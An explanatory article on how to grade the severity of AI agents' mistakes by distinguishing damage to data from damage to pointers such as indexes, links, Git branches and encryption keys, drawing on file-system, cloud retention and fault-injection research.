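# Damage to data and damage to pointers: grading the severity of AI agents' mistakes

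## What is the difference between damaging data and damaging what points to it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Some of its mistakes destroy data, while others leave the data intact but break something that points to it, such as an index, a link or a folder listing. Anyone who records agents' mistakes, or tests agents before release, has to decide how bad each one was. The two kinds are easily confused because a file may appear to the user to be missing in either case.

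Data is the content that a person or program ultimately wants, such as the text of a file or the rows of a table. A pointer is anything that people or programs use to find or select data, such as a file name, an index, a link or a registry entry. Data damage destroys or alters the content, while pointer damage leaves the content unchanged but makes what leads to it missing or wrong. These working definitions draw on textbooks and storage research, but no published work seems to compare the severity of the two kinds of damage. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) addresses a different question, which is what in the world an agent's values refer to.

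### One folder, four mistakes

Suppose a company keeps this year's 1,000 invoices in one folder on a server and asks an agent to tidy up.

The agent might overwrite the invoice files. Each invoice would keep its name and its place in the folder, but the amounts and addresses inside would be gone, recoverable only from a copy elsewhere. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2021) explain in *Interlude*, a chapter of their operating-systems textbook, that on Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, a common way of creating a file also cuts any existing file of the same name to zero bytes. An agent that means to start a new file can therefore empty an old one.

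Or it might delete the search index, the list of which words occur in which invoices. All 1,000 files survive with their names, so anyone can still open the folder and browse, but the search box finds nothing until the software reads the files again.

The agent might remove the directory entry for the "invoices" folder, which is the line in the enclosing folder that records its name and location. The folder's contents and its list of file names survive, but no path leads to them. An ordinary command to delete a whole folder goes further, because Unix doesn't allow a folder to be removed while it still has files in it. The command first removes the names of the files inside, and the system then marks their space as free. The old bytes can stay on the disk until the system overwrites them.

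Finally, staff may open the folder through a link called "current", and the agent might redirect that link to last year's folder. Both years' invoices survive intact under their own names, but anyone who opens "current" sees plausible invoices from the wrong year.

Only the overwriting is data damage, but it isn't always the worst of the four. If a payment program reads "current" every night, redirecting that link could easily cost the company more than overwriting 1,000 files that have a good backup.

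### How a name leads to content

A disk stores data in numbered blocks of equal size, typically 4 kilobytes each according to Princeton University's lecture notes *Naming in UNIX File Systems*. A file's content may be scattered over many blocks, so the system keeps a small record for each file, called an inode, that lists its block numbers in order, along with the file's size, owner and dates. Each inode has its own number, and a directory, or folder, is a list that pairs file names with inode numbers.

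To open /accounts/invoices/0417.pdf, the system looks up "accounts" in the top directory and gets a number. That number leads to an inode, which points to the blocks that hold another list of names. The system looks up "invoices" in that list and follows the same steps to the next list, where it looks up "0417.pdf". The number it finds there leads to the invoice's inode, and from there to the blocks that hold its text. If any link in this chain breaks, the system can't reach anything beyond the break, even though the data there is unchanged.

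Windows works in much the same way. The Sleuth Kit's *NTFS File Recovery*, a guide for forensic investigators, traces the file name cat.txt to entry 314 in a master table, and from there to cluster 539 on the disk ("cluster" is another name for a block). Pointers can be tiny compared with the data they lead to. In FAT, an older format, a directory entry takes 32 bytes, while the example chain in UMass Amherst's *FATs and Directory Entries* is 2,525 clusters long.

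Since the name is separate from the file, one file can have several names. *Interlude* demonstrates this by giving a file three names and removing them in turn. After the first two removals, the content is still there under the remaining name, because the system counts the names that lead to each inode and frees the blocks only when the count reaches zero. This is why the Unix operation for deleting a file is called "unlink". It removes a pointer, and the content may or may not be lost as a result. *How to Explain Deleted Data* (2018), a blog post on digital forensics, explains deletion to lay audiences by comparing it to striking a chapter from a book's table of contents but leaving the pages in. A patient reader could still find the chapter by leafing through the book.

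### The same arrangement elsewhere

Computers use this pattern well beyond the file system.

| Where | The pointer | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Database index | A sorted list of the values in one column, with the location of each row | Rows of a table |
| Web link | An address written into a page | Whatever the server returns for that address |
| Program search path | An ordered list of folders | The program that runs when someone types its name |
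| Package registry | An entry with a package's name and version | The code that an installer downloads |
| Internet address record | A domain name paired with a numeric address | A server |
| Git branch | A name paired with the identifier of a saved version | That version and the history behind it |

Pointers differ in whether the data can still be reached without them. A manual passage on the wiki for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, compares a database index to the index at the back of a book, which saves the reader from going through every page. Without the index, the database can still answer a query by reading the whole table, but slowly. Losing a server's address record is worse, because few people know the server's numeric address.

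Git, the program most software developers use to keep the history of their code, is an intermediate case. It gives every saved version, or commit, a long identifier made of letters and digits. A branch is a name for a commit, which Git's documentation calls "a simple pointer or reference to the head of a line of work". Without the name, a developer could still look up the history, but would have to remember the identifier. Git also keeps a file called HEAD that normally holds the name of the current branch, so HEAD is a pointer to a pointer.

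Search paths and registries determine which program a computer uses, as well as where to find it. When one of them is wrong, the computer may run or install a different program from the one the user asked for, which is a more active harm than a missing file.

### Five ways a pointer can fail

A pointer can be missing. If the agent removes the only directory entry for the invoice folder, the invoices become orphaned data, which means they still exist but no pointer leads to them. If a file has two names and the agent removes one, the file can still be reached through the other.

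A dangling pointer still exists, but its target is no longer there. *Interlude* shows one with a symbolic link, a small file that contains only the path of another file. If you create a file, make a symbolic link to it and then delete the file, any attempt to read through the link fails with the message "No such file or directory". Moving the file to another folder would produce the same message. So a dangling pointer may mean that data was lost, or only that the pointer needs a new address.

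The redirected link to last year's invoices is a misdirected pointer, one that looks intact but leads to an existing but wrong target. *Resilience in Numerical Methods* (Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller, 2014) describes the equivalent in scientific computing, where a corrupted position in a list makes the program read the wrong number, and the error then behaves like an error in the data. A misdirected pointer can also damage data. *Analyzing the Effects of Disk-Pointer Corruption* (Bairavasundaram, Rungta and colleagues, 2008) points out that when a corrupt pointer leads to space belonging to something else, the system may write there and destroy what it held. In the invoice example, a program that saves new invoices through "current" would put them in last year's folder, and any that shared a file name with an old invoice would replace it.

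Stale pointers were once correct but are now out of date. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *File System Links*, another set of lecture notes, gives the example of a user who adds a second name, in a personal folder, for a file in a shared library. An administrator later removes the library file and puts a new version in its place. The name in the user's folder still leads to the old version, which survives because that name keeps its link count above zero. Some staleness is by design. Git records where each branch on a server stood at the last contact, and colleagues may have added work since.

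A shadowed pointer is correct and its target is intact, but the computer finds another entry first and uses that instead. If an agent installs a second copy of a program in a folder that comes earlier in the search path, the program's name will start the new copy, even though the old one is unchanged. The same can happen in Git, which can record a branch either in a small file of its own or as a line in a shared list. O'Reilly's *Working with branches* notes that the small file takes precedence, so a wrong identifier there would hide a correct one in the list.

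### Records and derived data

How much a loss matters depends partly on whether the lost thing was the original. Martin Kleppmann's *Designing Data-Intensive Applications* (2017), a standard book on databases, separates systems of record from derived data. A system of record holds the authoritative version. New information goes there first, and if another copy disagrees with it, the system of record is right by definition. Derived data is the result of transforming existing data. Kleppmann writes, "If you lose derived data, you can recreate it from the original source." Indexes and caches, which are stores of ready-made answers, are derived data.

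Many indexes, though not all pointers, are derived from the data they point to. Kleppmann (2016), in *Making Sense of Stream Processing*, describes a secondary index (an extra index on some column of a table) as a redundant structure that speeds up reading, and PostgreSQL's *REINDEX* command rebuilds an index from the rows of its table. Bairavasundaram and colleagues likewise argue that many indexes in a file system only improve performance, so losing one should not bring the system down.

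But a pointer can also hold information that exists nowhere else. If a clerk has moved forty scanned invoices into a folder called "disputed", the location of the files may be the only record of the dispute. Data can also be derived. If the 1,000 invoices are exports from an accounting database, someone can replace overwritten copies by exporting them again. Kleppmann likewise notes that whether a database is a system of record or a derived system depends on how an application uses it. Together, the two distinctions give four cases. This grid is an inference from Kleppmann's distinction and is not in the book.

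| | Source of record | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scanned invoices with no other copy | Invoices exported from an accounting database |
| Pointer | The folder "disputed", filled by hand | The search index over the invoices |

On this view, a rule that treats damage to pointers as minor and damage to data as serious would get the bottom left cell wrong. Whether anyone can rebuild a pointer depends on what other information survives.

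### The line moves with the layer

Whether something counts as a pointer also depends on which level of the system one considers. Princeton University's notes describe the Unix file system as five layers, from numbered blocks at the bottom to full paths at the top, each with its own kind of name. Directories are one of these layers, but Unix stores each directory as a special type of file, with an inode and blocks like any other. FAT also keeps directory entries in the same area of the disk as the files. If an agent scrambles the blocks that hold the invoice folder's list of names, it has damaged data at the level of the disk, but for the accountant, who uses the list to find invoices, it has damaged pointers.

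What a user calls data damage can also begin as a change of pointer. *Interlude* describes how a careful text editor saves a file. The editor writes the new version under a temporary name and then renames it, so that the new version takes over the old file's name in a single step. The user would say that the editor has overwritten the file, but on the disk the old version has lost its name, and its blocks may keep their content until the system reuses them.

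For numerical programs, Elliott and colleagues define data as whatever the mathematical method requires in theory, and metadata as whatever a particular program needs to carry out the method, including pointers and indices. This division is sensible but sometimes awkward. A sparse matrix, for example, is a large table of numbers, mostly zeros, and programs often store only the nonzero entries and their positions. The positions are metadata under this definition, yet they can take up as much room as the values, and without them there is no way to tell where each value belongs in the table.

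The natural layer for grading an agent's mistake is the one at which the affected person or program works, which depends on what they were ultimately trying to get. An accountant wants the invoices, so the folder listing is a pointer. A librarian who has spent a year compiling a page of links wants the links themselves, so they are data, even though each one also points to something else. This choice of layer is a convention, and a grader who picks a different one will sometimes classify the same event differently.

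### What "deleted" leaves out

In any of these four cases, the accountant might come in the next morning and report that the agent deleted the invoices. If the agent overwrote the files, they open but the invoices are not in them. If the index is gone, a search for a customer's name finds nothing. If the directory entry is gone, there is no folder, and if the link was redirected, "current" holds nothing from this year.

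Technical usage is not much stricter. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a deleted file as one that has been "logically, but not necessarily physically, erased", which leaves open whether the content still exists. A grader who has only the word "deleted" would have to give the same grade to the loss of a search index that the server can quickly rebuild and the loss of 1,000 invoices that nobody can recover.

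## When can a broken pointer be rebuilt, and when is it as bad as lost data?

Many broken pointers fall somewhere between a search index that the server can quickly rebuild and invoices that nobody can recover. One way to grade them is by how much of the lost pointer someone could work out from what remains, and how much effort that would take. In information theory, the missing part is the conditional information of the pointer given the data, which is the number of bits someone with the data would still need to restore the pointer. The measure is standard, but applying it to agents' mistakes is an inference, and no published severity scale seems to use it.

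### Counting what is missing

Suppose that N versions of the lost pointer would fit everything that people still know. If all of them are equally likely, log₂ N bits are missing, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find the right one. If some are likelier than others, the missing information is smaller:

H(pointer | what remains) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that version i is correct. If only one version fits, the result is zero.

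When the agent redirected the link "current" to last year's invoices, the correct target was lost. If the server has eight yearly folders, three bits are missing (log₂ 8 = 3), and anyone who knows what year it is can supply them. The folder called "disputed", which a clerk filled by hand, is harder to rebuild. If an agent moves its forty invoices back among the other 960, it takes about 238 bits, or 30 bytes, to specify which forty of the 1,000 they were, and the invoices may contain nothing that identifies them. But "what remains" also includes backups, logs, emails and people's memories, so one email from the clerk listing the forty invoices would reduce the missing information to zero.

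### An index, a thousand names and a key

A lost search index can be rebuilt from the surviving files without losing information, because it is derived data. Rebuilding only takes time, which can matter if there are enough files. In *Accelerating Filesystem Checking and Repair with pFSCK*, Domingo, Stratton and Kannan (2020) studied the related job of checking and repairing a file system's pointers after a crash. A checker can work out which blocks are in use, for example, by going through the inodes. The standard Linux checker took longer in proportion to the number of files, and the researchers warn that checking a file system the size of a data centre's could take hours or even days. pFSCK, which spreads the work over many processor cores, was up to 2.6 times as fast. These times don't carry over directly to a search index, which is a different structure, but rebuilding one also means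 reading every file.

Renaming files can destroy information when their contents don't reveal the original names. For example, an agent might take 1,000 temperature logs from identical sensors, each named after the room its sensor was in, and rename them 1.csv to 1000.csv in random order. Even if the list of rooms survives, there are 1000! ways to match the files to the rooms, so the missing information is log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 bits, which is roughly 1 kilobyte. Every reading is intact, but no amount of computing can show which room was too hot.

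Partial clues may help only a little. If the readings showed which of two 500-room floors each log came from, about 7,535 bits would still be missing. If the agent had instead renamed invoices that have their numbers printed on them, almost no information would be missing. Someone could restore the names by opening the files, though this might take several days.

An encryption key loosely fits the definition of a pointer, because it selects the real content from all the texts that the same encrypted file could decrypt to under different keys. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes), and losing it means losing everything it encrypts.

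Keys also show why the test has to count only what someone can feasibly compute. Only one key is likely to turn a long encrypted file into readable invoices, so mathematically the file already determines the key and nothing is missing. But there are 2²⁵⁶ keys to try, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. The test therefore has to treat all 256 bits as missing.

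The number of missing bits is a poor guide to the harm. The key is about a thirty-third the size of the list of room names, but losing it could make a company's entire archive unreadable. Whether any bits are missing matters most. If none are, the pointer can be rebuilt, and the severity depends on the time and labour that takes. If some are missing and nobody has a copy, the severity depends on what the pointer led to and how useful that is without it. The temperature logs would still give the building's average temperature without the room names, but the encrypted archive would be useless without its key.

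### Destroying a key

Cloud companies treat losing an encryption key as losing the data it protects. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* uses the term "crypto-shredded" for data whose key no longer exists. AWS warns customers of its key management service, KMS, that deleting a key makes the data encrypted under it unrecoverable.

Even a copy of the key may not be enough to recover the data. Some customers generate the secret part of a key themselves and import it into KMS, so they may still have it after they delete the key. With the ordinary symmetric type, which uses one secret both to encrypt and to decrypt, a new key made from the same secret can't decrypt the old data, because AWS ties each encrypted item to metadata unique to the original KMS key. In terms of the test, the pointer held more information than the 256 bits the customer kept. Asymmetric keys, however, have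 a public and a private half, and a customer who still has the private half can make a working replacement.

With an asymmetric key, the amount of lost data can keep growing after the private key is gone, because anyone who has downloaded the public key can still encrypt with it. These users get no error or warning, and nobody can decrypt what they produce. AWS also doesn't count how many items a key has encrypted, so the customer may not know how much data is at stake.

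### How a lost pointer becomes lost data

The answer to the test can change over time, because what remains can shrink. Deleted content stays on a hard disk with spinning platters until the system overwrites it, and some of it can survive for days, months or even years (Khan, 2017, *Identifying Factors Affecting Deleted File Persistence Through Empirical Study and Analysis*). Jones, Srivastava and colleagues (2017, *Understanding Deleted File Decay on Removable Media using Differential Analysis*) found in experiments with memory cards and USB storage that survival time depends on the sizes of the deleted file and the files that overwrite it, how often overwriting happens, and how the device divides up its space.

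Deleted files are much harder to recover from solid-state drives, which most new computers use. These drives must erase memory cells before writing new data to them, and erasing is slow. To let the drive do this in advance, the operating system sends it a command called TRIM, which lists the blocks that files no longer use. The drive then erases those blocks in the background.

In *Empirical Analysis of Solid State Disk Data Retention*, King and Vidas (2011) tested 15 solid-state drives, six of which supported the TRIM command. Under Windows XP, which doesn't send the command, they recovered nearly all the deleted blocks from those six drives. Under Windows 7, which does, they recovered almost nothing of a 650-megabyte file and at most about 27% of a small text file. Because the drives were the same, the difference is good evidence that TRIM prevented the recovery.

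Deleted data can also become unrecoverable very quickly. Hadi, Khan and Harris (2023), in *SSD Forensic*, deleted files from drives with TRIM switched on and copied the drives' contents after one minute, one hour and 12 hours. They recovered none of 115 files intact from a Micron drive, because corruption had set in within the first minute. From a SanDisk drive of the same capacity, they recovered 46 of 110 files of up to 5 gigabytes. These were small, old drives running under Windows 7, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current machines, but they show that recovery can depend on the make of the drive.

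Many Linux systems send the command in batches instead. According to the Linux manual's *fstrim(8)* page, once a week is sufficient for most desktops and servers, and Debian's *fstrim.timer* file sets a weekly schedule. Fedora, another version of Linux, turned the weekly run on by default, according to its *Storage* release notes. On such a machine, a file that an agent deletes could survive for anywhere from a few minutes to almost seven days, depending on how soon the next run is due.

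All of this applies only if the file system has marked the blocks as free. Nothing is freed when an agent redirects a link or renames a file, or when a fault wipes out a folder's entry but the inodes of its files still show them as in use. TRIM and ordinary reuse of space don't endanger data orphaned in this way. So when two files vanish from a folder, one may be safe indefinitely while the other is gone within a minute. This follows from how file systems free space, although none of these experiments tested it.

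### A deleted branch and an overwritten afternoon

Suppose an agent deletes a Git branch that holds a month of commits. The commits are still there, but the branch's pointer to them is gone, along with its reflog, the log of where that pointer has been. Git keeps a separate reflog for HEAD, which still lists any commit the developer has worked on directly. The developer can find the last commit's identifier there and recreate the branch with one command.

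The chance to rebuild a deleted branch expires. By default, Git keeps log entries for 90 days, but only 30 if the commit is no longer part of the current history, as is usual after a branch deletion. git-memo's *Garbage Collecting*, a set of notes on Git, explains that a commit is safe from removal as long as a log lists it. Once no log or branch leads to it, Git's clean-up removes it if it is more than two weeks old. If nobody ever worked on the deleted branch in that copy of the project, HEAD's log may not list its commits at all, and the next clean-up could remove a month-old commit. These periods are minimums, since the clean-up runs only from time to time. By default, the automatic version waits until there are about 6,700 loose objects.

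Now suppose the developer has spent an afternoon editing a file without committing, and the agent replaces the file with an older version. The file name still works and Git reports nothing missing, but Git never had a copy of the afternoon's edits. They are lost immediately unless a text editor or a backup kept a copy. The month of work on the deleted branch was safer because it had been committed to Git.

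Some damage falls in between. When a developer runs "git add" to prepare a commit, Git stores the content of the files. If an agent then discards the prepared changes, the content survives for about two weeks as objects without file names. The developer can recover the text but has to work out which file each piece belongs to, as with the temperature logs, although code usually contains more clues than temperatures do.

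### Waiting periods in the cloud

Cloud services deliberately delay destroying data. When someone deletes a file from Google Cloud's storage service, it disappears from normal listings, but the customer can restore it for seven days by default. The same protection covers overwritten files, so damage to data can also be undone during that period. But if someone deletes the entire project that the files belong to, the customer can't use this feature to restore any of them.

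Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which stores keys and passwords, keeps deleted items for 90 days by default. Any user with the right permission, including an agent, can purge them immediately unless the customer has switched on a further protection, which is off by default. Restoring a whole vault brings back its data but not the records of who may use it, which are some of the pointers to that data, so someone has to recreate them.

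Azure keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default. Google Cloud can hold a key for between one and 120 days before destroying it, according to its *Key version states*, but the customer has to choose the period when creating the key. AWS's key service for payments has a shorter default waiting period than KMS, so these periods differ even within one company.

| Deleted item | Default window | Range the customer can set | Provider |
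|---|---|---|---|
| Git log entry, commit in current history | 90 days | Immediate to never | Git |
| Git log entry, commit outside current history | 30 days | Immediate to never | Git |
| Git object that nothing lists | 2 weeks | Immediate to never | Git |
| File in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | Google Cloud |
| Azure backup | 14 days | Up to 180 days | Microsoft |
| Key in AWS KMS | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | AWS |
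| Key in AWS Payment Cryptography | 7 days | 3 to 180 days | AWS |
| Key in Google Cloud KMS | 30 days | 1 to 120 days for most keys | Google Cloud |
| Key in Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Microsoft |

A key that is waiting for deletion doesn't work, so programs that depend on it start to fail while its owner can still notice and cancel the deletion. AWS suggests setting an alarm for attempts to use such a key. These warnings could easily miss the key to an archive that the company opens only once a year, because nobody may try to use it during a 30-day waiting period.

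A grader therefore needs to know when somebody noticed the damage, as well as what the agent did. If key deletion has a 30-day waiting period, the mistake causes an outage when the owner cancels the deletion on day 29, but a permanent loss when the owner finds out on day 31.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into five classes by whether someone can undo them. The classes describe what happens when an action succeeds as requested.

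| Class | Name | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing will do it |

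R1 applies only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. R3 also covers any change to access, credentials or availability, and R4 includes disclosing information to outsiders.

The classes don't distinguish between data and pointers, and this section's cases would fall into several of them. A deleted search index looks like R2, because rebuilding it is a known action with a limited cost. Redirecting "current" could be R1 if someone recorded the old target, but not if a supplier has already received payment for last year's invoice. A key awaiting deletion would be R3 because it is a credential, and R4 after the window closes. These placements are inferences from the definitions, and other readers might well choose differently.

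Waghmare and Sufi found considerable disagreement when they checked their own labels. With AI assistance, they had drafted a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, rating 148 and leaving two undecided. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi supplied the first nine ratings one at a time, one of them on an AI's recommendation, and approved the other 139 in batches from an AI's proposals. Because a coauthor working from AI suggestions is not an independent judge, the 75 matches don't show how accurate the registry is, as the paper acknowledges.

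The ratings matched the registry on most tools at the extremes, 28 of 34 in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of the 31 tools the registry had labelled R1 kept that rating. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. It seems fairly easy to recognise an action that changes nothing or one that nobody can take back, but much harder to be sure that an undo will restore everything.

### What the undo experiments found

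Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, somebody else then edited it too, and the researchers tried to reverse only the agent's change. They compared three methods:

- Restoring the whole file from a copy made before the agent's edit erased the later work in all eight cases.
- Restoring the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit protected the later work in all eight, but it did so by leaving the agent's mistake in place.
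- A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the mistake and kept the later work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where they touched the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

The eight cases were two situations, each repeated with four slightly different text formats, so they are a demonstration and can't give a success rate. But the problem with whole-file restoration applies beyond these cases, because a copy made before the agent's edit can't contain anything people wrote afterwards.

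Tests on databases gave a similar result. In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. A check that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery, because the two were identical. When the agent had changed a value in an existing row, a more careful undo worked better. It restored the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written, and it left later changes to other rows alone.

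Some undo commands also leave traces or miss things. Deleting an SQLite table that numbers its rows automatically left behind an empty internal table. Git's documented way of undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit had completed a merge of two branches, it didn't restore the small files that record a merge in progress. The text was all there, but the repair had caused pointer damage because Git no longer had a record of which histories the developer had been joining.

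Finally, the researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a rich editor. If the page had saved every change locally, the text returned in all three browsers. So closing a tab can be pointer damage on one page and data damage on another, and an agent may have no easy way to tell which.

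### Does repointing spare later work?

These results suggest that repairing a pointer may put less of other people's later work at risk than restoring a backup does. Restoring a backup writes old content over new, while repairing a pointer only changes where it leads.

One of the Git tests is a counterexample, because a repair that only moved a pointer removed the wrong person's work. An agent made a commit, and a contributor added another on top of it. The undo command moves the branch name back by one commit, which removes the agent's commit only if it is still the latest. It wasn't, so the command dropped the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi saw this in both of their test cases.

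Still, the harm was milder than in the file experiment, where restoring the whole file had overwritten the later text. Here the dropped commit was orphaned, but the contributor's file was still on disk. Under Git's defaults, the commit should be recoverable through the log for 30 days, though the researchers didn't test this because their measurements excluded the log. The inference therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that careless repointing tends to do less harm than careless restoring because it usually orphans later work instead of destroying it.

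The redirected invoice link has the same problem. Suppose staff saved thirty new invoices through "current" while it led to last year's folder. Pointing the link back to this year's folder is correct, but the thirty invoices stay in last year's. They are intact, but someone has to know to look for them.

Even the weaker claim depends on the system. If a Google Cloud customer restores a deleted file after a newer one has taken its name, the restored file can replace the newer one, but the service keeps the replaced file for its own retention period, so restoring a backup there doesn't immediately destroy later work either. In the Git test, a simple check that the branch still ended at the agent's commit was enough to stop the faulty undo and keep the contributor's commit in both cases. The safety of later work seems to depend less on whether the repair touches data or a pointer than on whether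 the system checks for changes first and keeps what it replaces.

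## How far does each kind of damage spread, and what detects it?

Mistakes of the same size can spoil one file or shut people out of a whole disk, depending on where they fall. A mistake's reach is the number of files, users or systems it affects. In *Themis*, Son (2026) damaged four places on a disk that used ext2, an old Linux file system, and recorded the effect of each change.

| What changed | What happened | Reach |
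|---|---|---|
| One bit in a file's content | The file opened normally, with a wrong character in it | One file |
| The size recorded in a file's inode | The file's reported size went from 22 to 233 bytes | One file |
| The length recorded for a directory entry | The directory's named files vanished from its listing | One directory |
| One bit in the superblock, which describes the whole volume | The system couldn't open the volume | Every file |

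The file with the wrong character opened without an error because ext2 keeps no checksums of file content. A checksum is a short number computed from the content, and it no longer matches if the content later changes. Nobody could overlook the loss of the whole volume, however.

The directory lost its names because an entry recorded the wrong length. The system uses each ext2 entry's length to find the next entry, so it can't follow the list past a wrong one. The files behind those names are probably orphaned data, since nothing had touched their content.

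The damage with the widest reach may also have been the easiest to repair. The bit that Son flipped in the superblock belongs to a number that marks a disk as ext2. It is the same on every ext2 disk, so a repair program could restore it without any other information. The wrong character affects almost nothing, but only someone with another copy of the file can be sure what the original was. Son didn't test repairs, so this comparison is an inference.

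Son describes all four changes as single-bit flips. But 22 and 233 differ in all eight bits of a byte, and the tool's list of commands also describes the directory change as a change to a byte. Only the changes to the file's content and the superblock were clearly single-bit flips.

Each result comes from a single run, which would normally be weak evidence because a computer can misbehave for unrelated reasons. But Son ran Linux on a hypervisor, a program beneath the operating system that controls its memory and disk, and used it to copy the machine's state exactly, so the damaged and undamaged machines started out identical except for the change. Son argues that any later difference must come from that change, which is slightly too strong because timing can also cause differences. In another of Son's tests, nine runs from the same copy ended in nine different states because the program read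 a processor timer that kept running. Still, timing is unlikely to make a disk unreadable, so the conclusion seems safe for the effects in the table.

A single run can't show how common an effect is, though. Corrupting a different bit in the same superblock might do no harm, and other file systems store and check data differently.

### 360 wrong pointers

Bairavasundaram and colleagues tested wrong pointers far more systematically in their 2008 study of disk-pointer corruption. A disk holds too many pointers, each with too many possible wrong values, to test them all, so they assumed that a file system's behaviour depends only on the type of pointer and the type of block it wrongly leads to. They took 14 of the 15 pointer types in NTFS, the standard Windows file system, and pointed each one to up to 27 kinds of place, such as another file, free space or a location beyond the end of the disk.

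This gave 360 cases. In each, software between NTFS and the disk replaced the pointer with a wrong value as NTFS read it. A test program then opened the volume and, where the pointer required it, created, read or wrote a file.

| What NTFS did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault and recovered | 51 | 14% |
| Detected the fault but didn't recover | 145 | 40% |
| Detected the fault and caused further corruption | 42 | 12% |
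| Didn't detect the fault | 122 | 34% |

NTFS detected 66% of the faults but recovered from only 14%. Users could no longer open the volume in 133 cases (37%), and they lost data or metadata in 102 (28%). Windows crashed in 22 cases, and everything worked normally in 61. The researchers count data as lost when nobody can reach it any more, so much of the lost data was probably orphaned. NTFS overwrote the content of users' files in only eight cases.

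Detection depended mainly on whether the pointer's target carried a marker. Many of NTFS's own structures begin with one, such as "FILE" or "INDX", so NTFS can detect when a pointer leads to the wrong kind of thing. But four types of index share the marker "INDX", and a pointer to the wrong one passed the check. User files have no marker because they can contain anything. Of the 26 wrong pointers to file content, NTFS missed 24, and in 20 cases it went on to damage whatever the pointer led to.

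NTFS also failed when it lost indexes it could have rebuilt. It keeps a list of who may use which files and two indexes to that list, both of which can be recreated from the list itself. When the researchers corrupted the pointer to either index, NTFS usually detected the problem but never rebuilt the index. Without one index, users could open existing files but couldn't create new ones. Without the other, NTFS reported an error and repeatedly tried and failed to open the volume. A grader who rated the loss of an index as minor because an index is derived data would have underrated the damage in this version of Windows.

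Some of the worst damage came from attempted repairs. When the pointer to the permissions list was wrong, it often led to something that didn't look like a permissions list. NTFS treated the pointer as correct and the target as corrupt, so it started a new list there, overwriting a healthy part of the disk. This happened in 24 cases. In 64 cases across the whole experiment, NTFS replaced a good spare copy of a pointer with the bad value.

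The researchers tried each kind of wrong value once, however likely it was, so these shares are not probabilities. They note that if errors were random, more than 99% of the wrong values would lie beyond the end of the disk, and NTFS detects those. An agent's errors are probably different, because an agent that redirects a link will usually choose a path that exists. That makes its mistakes more like the plausible wrong values that NTFS often missed.

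The tests ran on Windows XP, so the figures don't describe current versions of Windows. A smaller test of ext3, the successor to ext2, gave no better results. ext3 detected 55 of 93 faults and recovered from none. When it detected a fault, it usually reported an error and refused further changes to the disk.

### What newer file systems do

The poor results were typical of their time. *IRON File Systems* (Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2005) had already found that common file systems handled partial disk failures inconsistently and often badly. Its prototype, which added checksums and spare copies to a Linux file system, handled them much better and used little extra time and space.

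*Evaluating File System Reliability on Solid State Drives* (Jaffer, Maneas and colleagues, 2019) tested three newer Linux file systems by injecting more than 1,000 faults, including failed reads, lost writes and corrupted blocks. About 16% of the faults ended with a system crash or a volume that nobody could open, even after the repair program ran. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 37% for NTFS, because the faults weren't limited to pointers and the researchers also ran repair programs.

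The three systems differed widely. ext4, the successor to ext3, recovered from most faults with minor losses. When a directory block was damaged, ext4's repair program moved the surviving files into a folder called "lost+found", but the record of which folder each file had come from was gone.

Btrfs checksums everything, so it detected every corrupted block, including blocks of file content. But detection sometimes widened the damage, because Btrfs groups many files' records into one unit with one checksum and discards the whole unit if a single bit is wrong. A one-bit error could therefore remove entire directories. Btrfs also keeps two separate indexes for each directory, but when one was corrupt, it didn't use the other to restore it.

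F2FS, a file system for flash storage, had no way to detect a damaged directory block. Its repair program also collected unreachable files in one folder but didn't recreate their subfolders, so if two files from different subfolders had the same name, one overwrote the other. In the invoice example, a company that kept a "summary.pdf" in each of twelve monthly folders could end up with only one of them. The repair would have turned pointer damage into data damage.

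These tests used file system versions from about 2018, and developers have since fixed some of the faults that Jaffer and colleagues reported. The results still show that detecting damage, repairing it and limiting its reach are separate abilities. Btrfs, for example, was the best of the three at detecting damage but one of the worst at recovering from it.

### Silent damage to data

Fault-injection tests show what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur. To measure how often disks silently corrupt data, meaning without reporting it themselves, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) examined the records of 1.53 million disks in storage systems made by Network Appliance. The records cover 41 months from January 2004.

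Every block on these systems carried a checksum and a note of its file and its position in that file. A wrong checksum meant that the block's content had changed, while a wrong note meant that the system had followed a correct pointer but found the wrong content or an old version of the right content. The second problem can happen when a disk reports a write as complete but never wrote the data, or wrote it somewhere else.

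Wrong checksums turned up on 3,855 disks, or about one in 400. The median number on an affected disk was three, and the maximum was 33,000. Wrong notes turned up on only 365 disks. This roughly tenfold difference doesn't show how much more common data damage is than pointer damage, because a block with a wrong checksum may hold pointers, and a write that lands in the wrong place can also show up as a wrong checksum.

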